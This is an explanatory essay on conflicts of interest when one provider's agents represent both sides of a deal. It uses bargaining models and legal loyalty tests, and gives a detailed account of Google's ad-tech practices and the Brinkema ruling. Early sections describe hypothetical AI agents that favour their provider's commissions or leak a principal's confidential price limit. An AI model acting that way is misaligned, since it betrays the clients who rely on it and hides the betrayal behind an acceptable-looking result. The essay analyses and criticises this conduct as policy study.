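# Can one company's AI agents faithfully represent both the buyer and the seller?

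## One provider, two clients: the problem and the ad auction

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone instead of only giving advice. Bargaining is one of the tasks that firms have begun to give to agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists some examples. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Alibaba's Accio haggles with suppliers for buyers, and on Alibaba's resale site, Xianyu, a bot named FishBargain haggles for sellers. In law and economics, the person or firm an agent acts for is called its principal. The company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. A handful of companies build the models underneath most agents, so a buyer and a seller may easily have the same provider. Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) mentions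 this case, in which one company operates both of the agents settling a price, and leaves it as a problem for providers to solve.

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $120 for a used bicycle and the seller will accept $80 or more. Each has told an agent this limit in confidence, and both agents come from the same provider. Any price between the two limits leaves both people better off than no sale, and their combined gain is always $40. At $90, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10. At $115, the buyer gains $5 and the seller gains $35. Since every extra dollar for one client comes from the other, the provider cannot get both of them the best price, even with better software.

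The provider also has to earn money. If it takes 5% of the price, it earns $4 at $80 and $6 at $120, which gives it an incentive to favor the seller. That incentive is mild because the provider earns nothing if the deal fails. Raising the price from $100 to $110 increases the fee from $5 to $5.50, so a provider that expects to lose more than about one deal in eleven by pushing for the higher price would earn more by staying at $100.

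With a flat fee of, say, $5 a deal, the provider has no reason to prefer a high price, but it still wants the deal to close. This is nearly neutral if the buyer and seller have no one else to trade with. But suppose a shop down the road sells the same bicycle for $95. A faithful buyer's agent would refuse to pay the seller more than that, and would walk away if the seller held out. The provider earns nothing from a sale at the shop, so it would rather the agent settled at $100. Under either kind of fee, a dealer who lists a thousand bicycles a year is also worth more to the provider than a person who buys one.

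### What "faithful" could mean

People who ask whether an agent was faithful may have different tests in mind. The most demanding test requires the best possible result for each client. That means a price of $80 for the buyer and $120 for the seller, and one sale cannot have two prices. Agents from rival companies could not both pass this test either, so whatever a buyer loses by sharing a provider with the seller must be something other than a guaranteed $80.

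One can instead judge the agents' conduct by asking whether each tried as hard as it could for its own principal and kept that principal's limit secret. Two agents from one provider can pass this test at any price from $80 to $120. But effort is hard to observe. Drawing on the economics of delegation, Kolt notes that a principal often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether an agent did the work well, and that this gets harder as the task becomes more complex. A buyer who pays $112 does not know whether their agent could have got the price down to $98. The provider also decides how capable each agent is. If it gives the seller a stronger model than it gives the buyer, the buyer will do badly even if both agents try their hardest.

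The remaining test compares the outcome with the deal that two equally able, independent agents would have reached. Delaware courts apply a similar test to company directors who stand on both sides of a transaction. The directors must show that both the dealing and the price were fair, and having an independent committee bargain for the other side helps them do so. This comparison can reveal that a provider shades every deal by three dollars, which someone reading any single conversation would probably miss.

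But nobody observes the deal that independent agents would have made, and theory doesn't predict a single price for it. In the standard model of haggling by alternating offers, published by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, the split depends on how patient each side is. Each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction *b* of what it was for the buyer and *s* for the seller. If the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's share of the gain is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *bs*). With *b* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.8, the buyer takes about 71% of the $40, for a price of $91.43. If the two figures are swapped, so that the buyer is less patient than the seller, the buyer's share drops to about 36% and the price rises to $105.71. The prices differ by about $14 even though the bicycle is the same and the agents are equally skilled in both cases.

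For a single sale, the benchmark is a fairly wide range. It becomes more useful over thousands of sales, because the effects of hurried buyers and hurried sellers should roughly cancel out, revealing any consistent bias toward one side. It seems most sensible to define faithful representation by the agent's conduct and to use the independent-agents benchmark to check whether the agent actually behaved that way. A faithful agent makes a full effort, keeps its principal's secrets, and doesn't trade the principal's interests for those of the provider or the other side.

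### Three arrangements

How much can go wrong depends on what else the provider does. In the simplest arrangement, one company operates both agents. It holds both clients' instructions, sets both agents' abilities and collects any fee.

A looser connection arises when two separate companies build their agents on one provider's model. A maker of purchasing software and a maker of sales software might rent the same model without either knowing that the other does. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), distinguishes the developer, which trains the model, from the deployer, which puts an agent in front of users. In this case, one developer supplies two deployers. The developer typically charges by the amount of text its model reads and writes, so it earns no more if the agents agree on $120 than if they agree on $80, though it earns slightly more if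 they haggle for longer. Each deployer serves only one side of the deal. The two agents still share the model, with whatever bargaining habits it acquired in training, and perhaps the developer's servers, through which both sides' text may pass.

A provider has the most control when it also runs the marketplace, because it then writes the bargaining rules as well as supplying the agents. Anthropic set up a small version of this in a demonstration named Project Deal, in which copies of its model Claude traded employees' belongings with one another.

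### Four ways the conflict can act

The provider's income is the most familiar channel, and it works even with a single client. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because its company has an arrangement with that seller. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a similar purchase, with a possible commission. As that paper notes, the user still pays less than the maximum they had set, so nothing looks wrong to them.

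Someone who suspects such a pull can sometimes cancel it easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve language models, adding an instruction of thirty tokens (the word fragments that models read) removed the effect in every model, with the important exception of harmful sponsored products. This is encouraging for a person choosing among options on a screen, but it helps less when the person has handed over the whole purchase and never sees the options.

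Shared information does more damage in a two-sided deal, because how the whole $40 is split depends on what each side knows about the other's limit. A seller's agent that learned of the buyer's $120 limit could refuse every offer below $119. It could learn the limit without being sent a message, since both agents might read from one memory store, or the provider might train next month's model on this month's negotiations, limits included. The legal duty of loyalty requires an agent to put its principal's interests first within the task it was given, so it forbids the agent to use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Kolt observes that AI agents may do something similar when a company uses their users' data to train new models.

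A provider that controls the bargaining rules can shift money between buyer and seller without revealing either side's secrets. In Rubinstein's model, if both sides are equally patient and each round of delay costs a tenth of the deal's value, the price is $98.95 when the buyer makes the first offer and $101.05 when the seller does. If the marketplace lengthens the wait between offers until each round costs half the value, those prices become $93.33 and $106.67. By choosing who offers first and how long replies take, the provider can move the price by more than $13, even when both agents bargain perfectly.

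The two agents may also behave alike in a way that favours one side, without anyone intending it. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract, some with the same model on both sides. In those, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen, Alibaba's models. Applied to the bicycle as an illustration, these shares would mean prices of $104, $100 and $92. The buyer in their game knows something about demand that the seller does not, so an even split is not the natural neutral point, and the shares alone don't show whether a model is fair or biased. But the game stayed the same, and the buyer's share still varied by 30 percentage points depending on the model. No agent earned a fee for favouring a side, and none had seen the other side's instructions.

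Similarity between the agents may affect whether they reach a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series than with others, with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini as the exception. Extra deals help a client who had no better option, but they may hurt the buyer who could go to the $95 shop down the road. A provider on a flat fee would profit from the extra deals even if it hadn't planned them.

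### How a display-ad auction works

One company has acted for both buyers and sellers in display advertising on a large scale for years. Display advertising is the trade in the banners and boxes that surround the text on websites and in apps. The agents in this market are older and narrower than a language model, and they bid instead of talking, but the bicycle problem still arises many times a second.

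A shoe maker, the advertiser, wants to reach runners. A newspaper, the publisher, has a space to fill each time a reader opens a page. The newspaper uses a publisher ad server, software that decides which ad fills the space. While the page loads, the ad server offers the space through an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions such spaces in real time. The exchange notifies several buying tools. Each tool estimates what this reader on this page is worth to the advertisers it serves and bids on their behalf. The exchange picks a winner, and the ad server puts the winner's ad on the page.

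Google has a product at every step. Its buying tools are Google Ads, formerly AdWords, and DV360, which larger advertisers use; its exchange is AdX; its ad server is DFP, and the last two now form part of Google Ad Manager. In most transactions on its exchange Google also stands on both the buying and the selling side, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Google Monopolizes Ad Markets Through Conduct Lawmakers Prohibit*. (A US court has since ruled against Google over parts of this business.)

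Prices in this trade are per thousand showings of an advertisement. Say that three tools bid $7, $4 and $3 for a space, and leave fees aside for a moment. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the next-highest bid, $4. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, $7. The publisher can also set a floor price, the lowest price at which it will sell, and the floor does different work under the two sets of rules. With the same three bids:

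| Floor price | Winner pays, second-price | Winner pays, first-price |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| $6.90 | $6.90 | $7.00 |
| $8.00 | no sale | no sale |

In a second-price auction, a floor set between the two highest bids becomes the price. A publisher who knew that the top bid was $7 could set the floor at $6.90 and take nearly everything the advertiser was willing to pay. When Google announced a rule change in 2019, it described publishers doing a cruder version of this. They compared their highest bids with the closing prices, saw the gap and raised their floors. Google warned that this practice erodes trust in second-price auctions. The top bid is equivalent to the bicycle buyer's $120, and whoever runs the exchange can see it.

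Trust matters because second-price rules encourage advertisers to bid what the space is worth to them, which makes sense only if nobody uses that bid against them. If nobody does, an advertiser that values the space at $7 has no reason to bid less, because its bid determines only whether it wins, and the next-highest bid sets the price. Bidding $6 would save it nothing against a rival bid of $4, since it would pay $4 either way. Against a rival bid of $6.50, it would lose space it could have won at a gain of 50 cents.

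In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser that bids its full $7 gains nothing by winning. Its buying tool has to estimate how far below $7 it can bid and still win, which the trade calls bid shading. In the example, the tool might bid $4.50, beat the $4 bid and keep $2.50 of value for its client, but it would risk losing to a $5 bid. Other exchanges began to test or adopt first-price auctions in 2017. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* describes Google's exchange as the last major one to switch, with a deadline of the end of 2019, and notes that buying tools, including DV360, already used algorithms to shade their bids.

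The change also simplified the auction process. Previously, Ad Manager might run a second-price auction among one group of buyers and then compare the winning price with other offers under first-price rules. Google planned to replace this with a single auction in which no buyer would learn another's price before bidding. It also promised to show publishers all the bids for their ad space, and to show bidders the price they would have needed to win.

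With fees included, an exchange that keeps a fifth of the price (an invented figure) earns 90 cents when the buying tool shades its bid to $4.50 and $1.20 when the tool bids $6. The advertiser wants the lower bid, but the publisher and a company that owns both the buying tool and the exchange earn more from the higher one, just as the provider charging a 5% fee earns more from a $120 bicycle. Through the exchange, the company can also see the rival bids that the tool is supposed to guess.

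Google also controls the auction's rules. Under the 2019 changes, a publisher must set the same floor for all buying tools. Google gave fairness among buyers as the reason, but the change also meant that a publisher who distrusted Google's own tools could no longer set a higher floor for them. In an Ad Manager help page from about 2024, Google explains that the highest net bid wins, meaning the bid after subtracting Google's share and an allowance for the chance that the advertisement fails to load. The winner never pays more than it bid, and the publisher receives the closing price less Google's share, but at least the floor it set. Google adds that it may run limited experiments to improve the auction, which may change the standard rules, alter the price a publisher has set for a space, or discount some buyers' bids. These experiments may well raise revenue for everybody, but a publisher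 or an advertiser cannot readily tell from its own screen whether its auction was part of one.

### Whether the tools are agents

A buying tool is an agent in the everyday sense. The shoe maker gives it a budget and a goal, and the tool decides which auctions to enter and how much to bid. Each bid commits the shoe maker's money, and the shoe maker could not review every decision. The publisher depends on its ad server in a similar way. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's article calls both kinds of software middlemen, and compares Google to a firm that ran the New York Stock Exchange and also owned the bank Goldman Sachs, with no formal rules about conflicts of interest. Srinivasan (2019), in *Why Google Dominates Advertising Markets*, also compares advertising to share trading, where regulators require fair access to data and speed, manage intermediaries' conflicts of interest and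 demand disclosures about trades. She asks whether advertising should adopt those principles. The UK competition authority's *Appendix M*, on intermediation in open display advertising, asks which combinations of functions create a conflict of interest and where in the chain that conflict is likely to harm advertisers or publishers.

The legal answer is much less settled. Riedl and Desai quote the Restatement of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent, and Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. They also think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the company behind the software, because the user does not directly control what the company does.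 *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* reaches a different conclusion, that an AI agent that held back information about a competitor's product would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it, not of the user. In a passage Kolt quotes, the Restatement acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an intermediary in a transaction is one party's agent, an agent of several parties, or a service provider who is nobody's agent.

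The law has had much longer to work out its rules for human brokers who act for both sides, which is known as dual agency. Whichever of these labels applies, a buying tool's client has the same practical problem. If the tool bids $6 where $4.50 would have won, the shoe maker overpays by $1.50 per thousand showings, but its account will show an auction won for less than the $7 it was prepared to pay.

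## What the US court found about Google's control of both sides

A government that sues the provider can demand emails and auction records that the shoe maker never sees. The Justice Department and eight US states sued Google over its advertising tools in January 2023, and nine more states joined in April. The trial lasted three weeks in September 2024. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) counted 39 live witnesses and deposition testimony from 20 more. Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the case in Virginia without a jury and issued her opinion on liability on April 17, 2025 (*United States v. Google LLC*, 778 F. Supp. 3d 797).

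The plaintiffs claimed that Google had monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers, ad exchanges, and what they called advertiser ad networks, meaning Google Ads and similar tools. They also claimed that Google had tied its exchange to its ad server, so that a publisher had to take one to get proper use of the other. Brinkema ruled against Google on ad servers, exchanges and the tie, and in its favor on ad networks. All four claims concern "open-web" display advertising, the banners on sites that sell space through these shared tools. Facebook, for example, falls outside the definition because it sells the space inside its own service.

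### Why publishers could not easily leave

Google was strongest on the publisher's side. In its closing slides, the Justice Department put DFP, the ad server, at 91% of its market and AdX, the exchange, at 56%, with the next exchange at 6%. A 56% share does not prove a monopoly by itself, and Brinkema also considered AdX's fee, which had stayed at 20% of the price for about a decade, leaving the publisher $4 from a space that sold for $5. According to an internal Google document in the slides, the fee held up because AdX came with advertisers that publishers could not reach any other way, not because there was "20% of value in comparing 2 bids to one another". The government alleged that Google's tools together took 36 cents of each advertising dollar, according to ABC News' *At Google antitrust trial, documents say one thing*.

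Those advertisers were Google Ads customers, many of them small businesses that had come to Google to advertise beside search results. With limited exceptions, Google Ads bid on display space for them only through AdX, so a publisher that wanted their money needed AdX. To get AdX's live bids, the publisher also needed DFP, because Google didn't let AdX compete in real time inside any other ad server. Scott Spencer of Google described the link between Google Ads and AdX in a 2013 email that the Justice Department showed in its opening. He wrote that the goal should be "all or nothing", with publishers either using AdX or losing access to Google's demand.

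In theory, publishers could avoid the second link by using AdX Direct, a product that let them use AdX without DFP. A Google engineer, Nitish Korula, called it a "concept for antitrust" in a 2020 chat.

Gannett, the newspaper company that owns *USA Today*, illustrates how much revenue a publisher could lose by leaving Google's ad server. Its witness, Tim Wolfe, testified that Google's exchange, AdX, brought in about half of the company's automated ad revenue, and at times 60%. Halving the ad server's fee would not have made up for losing that revenue. Suppose a publisher earns $100 from automated sales, $50 of it through AdX, and pays $4 for its ad server. Switching to a rival that charges half as much would save it $2. Even if other buyers replaced 90% of the AdX revenue, which is a generous assumption, the publisher would lose $5. Former Facebook executive Brian Boland testified that Facebook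 considered building its own ad server but gave up, partly because it expected to have no access to AdX's bids.

Google argued that integrating DFP and AdX made trading faster and safer, and that the law does not require a company to deal with its rivals. Brinkema rejected both defenses. She found that Google had tied the two products together for more than a decade, through both its contracts and its engineering. This restricted Google's own customers, the publishers, who wanted to use AdX with an ad server of their choice.

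This matters for representation because a client who dislikes an agent's divided loyalties can normally hire another agent. If the bicycle seller could reach half of all buyers only by hiring the buyers' own provider, the seller might fully understand the conflict and agree to it but still have no real choice.

### First Look: a live bid against an old average

DFP originally could not collect live bids from several exchanges at once. A publisher ranked the exchanges by the average price each had paid in the past, and DFP offered the ad space to them in that order until one bought it. But Google let AdX bid live before any other exchange received the offer, and AdX won if it beat the highest average price the publisher had entered for the others. The industry called this First Look.

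Suppose a rival exchange has paid $2 on average, but one of its advertisers would bid $4 for this particular reader. DFP gives AdX a floor of $2. An AdX buyer bids $3 and gets the space for about $2, and the rival never gets to bid. The publisher loses roughly $2 per thousand showings. In the government's diagram, AdX takes a space at $1.06, although OpenX, fifth in line, would have bid $1.40.

The damage can build up. A rival might average $2 by paying $4 for one reader in three and $1 for the other two. If AdX's buyers also recognize the valuable readers, they can buy those for just over $2 and leave the rest, which lowers the rival's average to $1. A publisher that updates its figures will then enter $1 as the new floor, and AdX can buy for even less the next month. Facebook employees, whose company bought space through rival exchanges, complained in documents shown at trial that Google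 could "cherry-pick the best supply."

Google justified First Look by saying it raised publishers' revenue. This is true compared with a ranked list and no live bidding, since a publisher never got less from AdX than the average price it had entered, and often got more. First Look compares less well with asking everyone for a live bid. Brinkema counted it among the practices that moved sales to AdX and kept rivals from reaching the scale they needed to compete.

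### Last Look: the rival's bid as a floor

Publishers used a method called header bidding to collect those other live bids themselves. Code in the header of their web pages asked several exchanges for bids before the page called DFP. Even Google's expert witness, the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, agreed when testifying that this was a good idea because it brings in more real-time bids. But DFP still made the final decision. Publishers entered the best header bid in DFP as a price to beat, and DFP passed it to AdX as a floor.

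Suppose a rival exchange bids $5.00 and an AdX buyer is willing to pay $8. Leaving out fees, the AdX buyer wins at $5.01, and the publisher gets a cent more than the rival offered. Whether this is harmless depends on what the $5.00 represented.

At the time, many exchanges ran their own second-price auctions and passed on only the resulting price. If the rival had one advertiser willing to pay $7 and another willing to pay $5, it would report $5. In a single second-price auction with all three advertisers, the AdX buyer would still have won, but it would have paid $7 instead of $5.01, so Last Look cost the publisher $1.99. If the AdX buyer had been willing to pay only $5.50, it would still have won at $5.01 with Last Look, even though the rival's advertiser was willing to pay $7. In a single auction, that advertiser would have won and paid $5.50.

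Rivals could respond by reporting the full $7, and they did roughly that when they began moving to first-price auctions in 2017. This change helped publishers more than it helped the rivals, because AdX could still win at $7.01. A rival exchange then wins only the ad spaces that no AdX buyer wants at its price.

Google argued that it never designed Last Look and that the effect came from publishers feeding header bids into a system built for something else. This argument has some merit. A publisher could also protect itself by entering the $5.00 bid as, say, $5.50, so that AdX had to beat the higher figure. But Google kept the arrangement for years, and Korula wrote that it gave AdX a "significant informational advantage." Brinkema found that it helped AdX take sales from rival exchanges. Last Look ended in 2019, when Google switched to a single first-price auction.

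Of the practices in the case, this one is closest to the leaked limit in the bicycle sale. A seller's agent often tells a buyer about another offer to push the price up. A faithful agent would tell every serious buyer, or let each of them improve on the others' offers. DFP worked for the publisher, but it disclosed the publisher's best outside offer only to Google's own exchange, and the auction ended without giving other exchanges a chance to improve their offers.

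### A fee that changed from sale to sale

Because AdX knew the floor it had to meet, it could also work out how far to lower its own fee. If a buyer on AdX bids $1.00 and the floor is $0.85, AdX's usual 20% fee leaves $0.80 and loses the sale, while a 15% fee leaves $0.85 and wins it. Google called the program that made this adjustment dynamic revenue share.

Competition is normally supposed to lower fees, and Google defended the program on those grounds, saying that it sold more spaces and that the publisher always received at least its floor. If no other buyer wanted the space, the discount produced a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and everybody gained. The discount becomes a problem when the floor is a rival's live bid.

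Suppose 100 spaces each receive a $1.00 bid. The best rival offer is $0.70 for 80 of them and $0.85 for the other 20. These figures are also invented.

| AdX's fee | Spaces AdX wins | AdX earns | Publisher earns in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on everything | 80 | $16 | $81 |
| 15% on everything | 100 | $15 | $85 |
| 15% only where needed | 100 | $19 | $81 |

An exchange that can't see rival offers must choose between the first two rows. It earns slightly more by keeping its fee high, but a little more competition would lead it to choose the second row, where the publisher gains $4. With Last Look, AdX could get the result in the third row, where it took all 20 of the rival's sales and the publisher received no more than before. Martin Pál of Google described dynamic revenue share as "yet another way for AdX to exploit the last look advantage." Brinkema likewise treated it as an extension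 of Last Look that drew further sales away from rival exchanges.

Google later changed the program so that AdX could recover its discounts by charging more than 20% on other sales. In the example, AdX would take 21.25% on the 80 easy sales to bring its average fee back to 20%. It would then earn $20 and the publisher $80, so the publisher would in effect be paying for the discount that had let AdX beat the publisher's other buyers.

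### One floor for every buyer

Publishers' only remaining way to limit their dependence on Google was to set a higher minimum price for Google's buyers than for others. A publisher might set a floor of $1.20 for AdX and $1.00 for OpenX. If AdX offered $1.10 and OpenX $1.05, the space went to OpenX, and the publisher gave up five cents.

That looks irrational on any single sale, but a firm that buys all its parts from one supplier may well pay a little extra to keep a second one in business. Some publishers also thought the ads from certain channels were poor quality and wanted a higher price for showing them. Google understood the first motive. One of its employees wrote that publishers had been willing to lose some revenue to depend less on Google overall.

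Google's unified pricing rules of 2019 stopped publishers from setting a higher price floor for AdX than for other exchanges. A publisher could raise the floor to $1.20 for everyone, and nobody would buy the space, or lower it to $1.00 for everyone, and AdX would win. Google argued that the rules treated buyers fairly, made auctions simpler, and kept an advertiser from facing different prices for the same space depending on the route its bid took.

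That last benefit is real, but internal messages make it hard to believe it was the whole reason. One employee questioned the motive for removing publishers' controls and later observed that "the primary objective is to help the buyside." Another warned that introducing the rules on their own would look extremely self-serving. In a third message, an employee proposed including the change in the larger move to first-price auctions, because publishers would object if they had the option under the new system and then lost it. Brinkema found the rules anticompetitive. They deprived publishers of a choice they valued and protected AdX from one of the few pressures it still faced. By May 2025, Google was offering to withdraw them as part of its proposed remedy (Google, 2025).

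### The stock-exchange remark

Some people inside Google had noticed the conflict long before the trial. On September 2, 2016, Jonathan Bellack, who managed advertising products there, emailed colleagues to ask whether there was a deeper issue with Google owning "the platform, the exchange, and a huge network." He added, "The analogy would be if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE." The Justice Department showed the email in its opening as exhibit PTX1547 and cited it in closing as PTX0367, the number Brinkema also used in her opinion.

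In the same email, Bellack suggested that Google might join with other big buyers and important publishers to create a neutral exchange that Facebook, Amazon and Verizon could also accept. But he thought the line between ad server and exchange had become so blurred that Google would almost have to put DFP into the neutral body as well. He also wrote that Google's original reason for owning DoubleClick, the company DFP came from, was to protect fair access to advertising space against hostile third parties.

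On the stand, Bellack dismissed the email as "late night, jet-lagged ramblings," ABC News reported, and said he did not think Google's control of both sides and the middle was an issue. He said he had been speculating about why some customers wanted to work around Google's technology. That may be so, and a remark about ownership isn't evidence of how Google treated any particular bid. But David Rosenblatt, who had run DoubleClick and joined Google when it bought the company, had used the same comparison as a selling point years earlier. "We're both Goldman and NYSE," he told staff, according to notes of a talk covered in XM's *Ex-Google exec said goal was to 'crush' competition, trial evidence shows*.

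### Who was hurt

Brinkema concluded that Google's conduct had deprived rivals of the ability to compete and had substantially harmed its own publisher customers, the competitive process and, ultimately, people who read the open web. She made no comparable finding for advertisers, so the last column here is an inference from how each practice worked.

| Practice | Publishers | Rivals | Advertisers using Google's tools |
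|---|---|---|---|
| Tie between AdX and DFP | could not freely choose an ad server | ad servers lost customers | little direct effect |
| First Look | sold below live offers | exchanges lost the best spaces | often bought cheaply |
| Last Look | received a cent above the next offer | exchanges lost sales they had led | often bought cheaply |
| Dynamic revenue share | little gain, and later a possible loss | exchanges lost close contests | won more often |
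| Unified pricing rules | lost a way to limit dependence | exchanges lost a price advantage | faced lower floors |

In the Last Look example, the AdX buyer saved the same $1.99 that the publisher lost. Google had reason to prefer this result even if it didn't care much about either side, because it earned fees on sales that might have gone elsewhere. Its own interest could therefore explain why, judged by these practices alone, it might seem to have been a faithful agent for advertisers and an unfaithful one for publishers.

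Keeping Google Ads on AdX is harder to defend from the advertiser's side. Suppose a publisher wants to receive $4 for a space. Through AdX, with its 20% fee, the advertiser has to pay $5.00. Through an exchange with a 10% fee (an invented figure), it would pay $4.44. A buying tool designed only to serve the advertiser would take the cheaper route, and some people at Google evidently agreed. In one internal message in the Justice Department's closing slides, an employee wrote that, from the perspective of Google Ads alone, the company would want to buy in all auctions whatever AdX's margin. In another, an employee complained that "we are artificially handicapping our buyside" to make AdX more attractive to sellers. The government picked these lines out of a very large record, and they are employees' opinions, but they do describe a provider limiting one client's agent to benefit another part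 of its business.

### Harm to competition and disloyalty to a client

Brinkema did not decide whether Google had been disloyal to advertisers. The claim closest to that question failed because, as Simpson Thacher explains, the plaintiffs had not shown that advertiser ad networks were a market, meaning a group of products that customers treat as substitutes for one another and for little else. A plaintiff must define a market before it can prove a monopoly, so the Justice Department's figure of 87% or 88% for Google's share could not support the claim.

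AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025) reports that Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland said the court had found that the company's advertiser tools and acquisitions "don't harm competition." That is fairly close on the acquisitions, since Brinkema held that the plaintiffs had not shown the purchases of DoubleClick and a smaller company, Admeld, to be anticompetitive when viewed in isolation. But it overstates the ruling on the advertiser tools. The claim about them failed for lack of a defined market, which leaves open whether the tools harmed competition, let alone how they affected the clients who paid for them.

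A company can violate either antitrust law or the duty of loyalty without violating the other. A provider with 2% of a market could betray all of its clients by showing every buyer's limit to every seller, without monopolizing anything. A monopolist could force publishers to use its ad server but run each auction with perfect fairness. It would break antitrust law, and the publishers would pay too much for the service, but the software would still be designed to get them the best price.

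The two bodies of law also treat a gain to the other side differently. Google argued that its tools formed a single market with advertisers on one side and publishers on the other. Under a 2018 Supreme Court decision about American Express, a court that accepts such a market must consider whether customers on both sides, taken together, were worse off. Brinkema rejected the single market. If she had accepted it, Google could have set the advertiser's $1.99 saving against the publisher's $1.99 loss. An agent accused of disloyalty can't use the other side's gain as a defense, so the bicycle seller's agent can't excuse a low price by pointing out that the buyer benefited.

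The government could also win by showing that Google's rules, over billions of auctions, weakened rivals and harmed publishers in general. It did not have to show how much any one newspaper had lost on a given day, as a client who wants money back usually does. In New York, some private plaintiffs asked for partial summary judgment, a ruling without trial on part of their claims, based on Brinkema's findings (Castel, 2025, *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*). Even a plaintiff who can rely on those findings still has to prove its own loss.

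Brinkema mainly condemned Google's conduct on the order of bidding, price floors and fees, all of which Google controlled because it ran the ad server and the exchange. A buying tool can also fail its client more directly, by changing the bid it makes for that client. Google ran two programs that changed bids, Bernanke in Google Ads and Poirot in DV360. In its closing argument, the Justice Department used Poirot to show harm to rival exchanges, quoting an internal report that Poirot had led DV360's customers to spend 7% more on AdX.

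## When the buying tool changes its client's bid

Project Bernanke came first, in 2013, and ran in Google Ads. Google Ads often has several clients who want the same ad space, so it must decide which of their bids to pass on to the exchange. Montoya's *How Google Manipulated Digital Ad Prices and Hurt Publishers, Per DOJ* (2023) shows that Google staff subtitled a strategy document about the program "Quantitative Easing on the Exchange", a joke about Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve. The account of how the program worked is mostly allegation, drawn from the Justice Department's complaint and an earlier one by a group of states led by Texas, which sued in December 2020.

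### The bid Google Ads held back

Suppose two Google Ads clients bid $10 and $8 for an ad space on AdX, and an advertiser using another company's tool bids $5. Under the second-price rules of the time, the $10 client wins. Ignoring fees, the price is $8 if Google Ads sends both bids and $5 if it holds back the $8 bid. The states allege that Google Ads held back bids like the $8 one, charged the winner as if it had sent them, and put the difference, $3 in this example, into a pool.

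In another auction, a Google Ads client bids $6 and an outsider bids $7. Normally the outsider would win and pay $6. Google Ads instead enters a bid just above $7, wins at a price of $7, charges its client $6 and covers the remaining $1 from the pool.

| | First auction | Second auction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning Google Ads client | pays $8 either way | gets the space for its full $6 | saves nothing |
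| Outside advertiser | loses either way | misses a space it would have had for $6 | $1 worse off |
| Publisher | gets $5 instead of $8 | gets $7 instead of $6 | $2 worse off |
| Pool | takes in $3 | pays out $1 | $2 left over |

*Here's how Google fleeced billions from advertisers and publishers* (Buckingham-Jones, 2022) retells the states' example, which has the same structure with larger numbers. Ford bids $19, Toyota $18 and Mazda $9. Ford pays $18, but the newspaper is paid as if the price were $9, so after AdX's 20% fee it receives $7.20 instead of $14.40. The trick works only if both top bids come from Google Ads clients. If the outsider had bid $8 in the first auction, the price would have been $8 whatever Google Ads did with its second bid.

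In the passage of its complaint that appears in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees*, the Justice Department alleged that Google Ads bid more than its clients were willing to pay for contested spaces and recovered the loss through fees of 50% or more where it had no competition. This differs from the earlier account but is compatible with it. In the first auction, the advertiser pays $8, AdX takes a fifth of the $5 price, and the publisher receives $4, so Google keeps half of what the advertiser paid.

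How much a publisher lost would have depended on where the pooled money was spent. The publisher in the table loses $3 and gets $1 back, and two more auctions like the second would return the rest. It could not come out ahead if everyone's bids and floors stayed the same, because the pool never raises a price by more than the amount it spends. But the states allege that from 2015 a second version, Global Bernanke, combined money from many publishers' auctions into one pool, so one newspaper's $3 could raise the price of another newspaper's space. The Justice Department alleged, in Montoya's summary, that Google Ads bid high for space from the publishers most likely to leave Google's tools and recovered the money from those least likely to leave. To tell them apart, Google Ads would have needed data from DFP, which was supposed to be working for the publishers.

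A third version, Bell, targeted publishers that refused AdX preferential access to their space. The states' complaint describes a switch from second-price to third-price treatment, which reduced AdX revenue by up to 40%. The Justice Department's complaint instead describes a cut of about 20% in Google's bids when a publisher gave a rival source of advertising the first look.

According to the states, Google's own analysis found that Bernanke, too, cut publishers' revenue by more than 40%. That figure more likely describes the publishers or auctions that fared worst than an average. The first auction in the example costs the publisher 37.5%, and later auctions give some of it back, so a 40% loss on everything a publisher sold through AdX would mean that nearly all of the pool went elsewhere. Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that the states' complaint was "full of inaccuracies and lacks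 legal merit."

### Who should have had the $3

Google's own clients seem unharmed at first. The $10 client pays $8, as it would have if both bids had gone to the exchange, and the $6 client gets a space it would have missed.

But an independent tool with the same two clients would also have held back the $8 bid. As Montoya explains, second-price rules gave a buying tool reason to send only one bid, since a second could only raise the price its own client paid. A faithful buyer's agent would therefore have withheld the bid, which saved the client $3. The publisher has no more reason to complain about the withheld bid than a bicycle seller has when a buyer doesn't mention that a friend wants the bicycle too.

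Charging the winner only $5 would have given clients a reason to overstate their bids. The $8 client could claim it would pay $11, have its bid sent forward, and get a space worth $8 to it for $5. Charging the winner the next client's bid removes that incentive. A faithful tool could still have returned the difference to its clients as a group, perhaps through lower fees. Under Bernanke, as alleged, one client's $3 went toward another client's purchase, and the second client gained little because it paid its full limit. Google Ads clearly gained, because it closed more sales.

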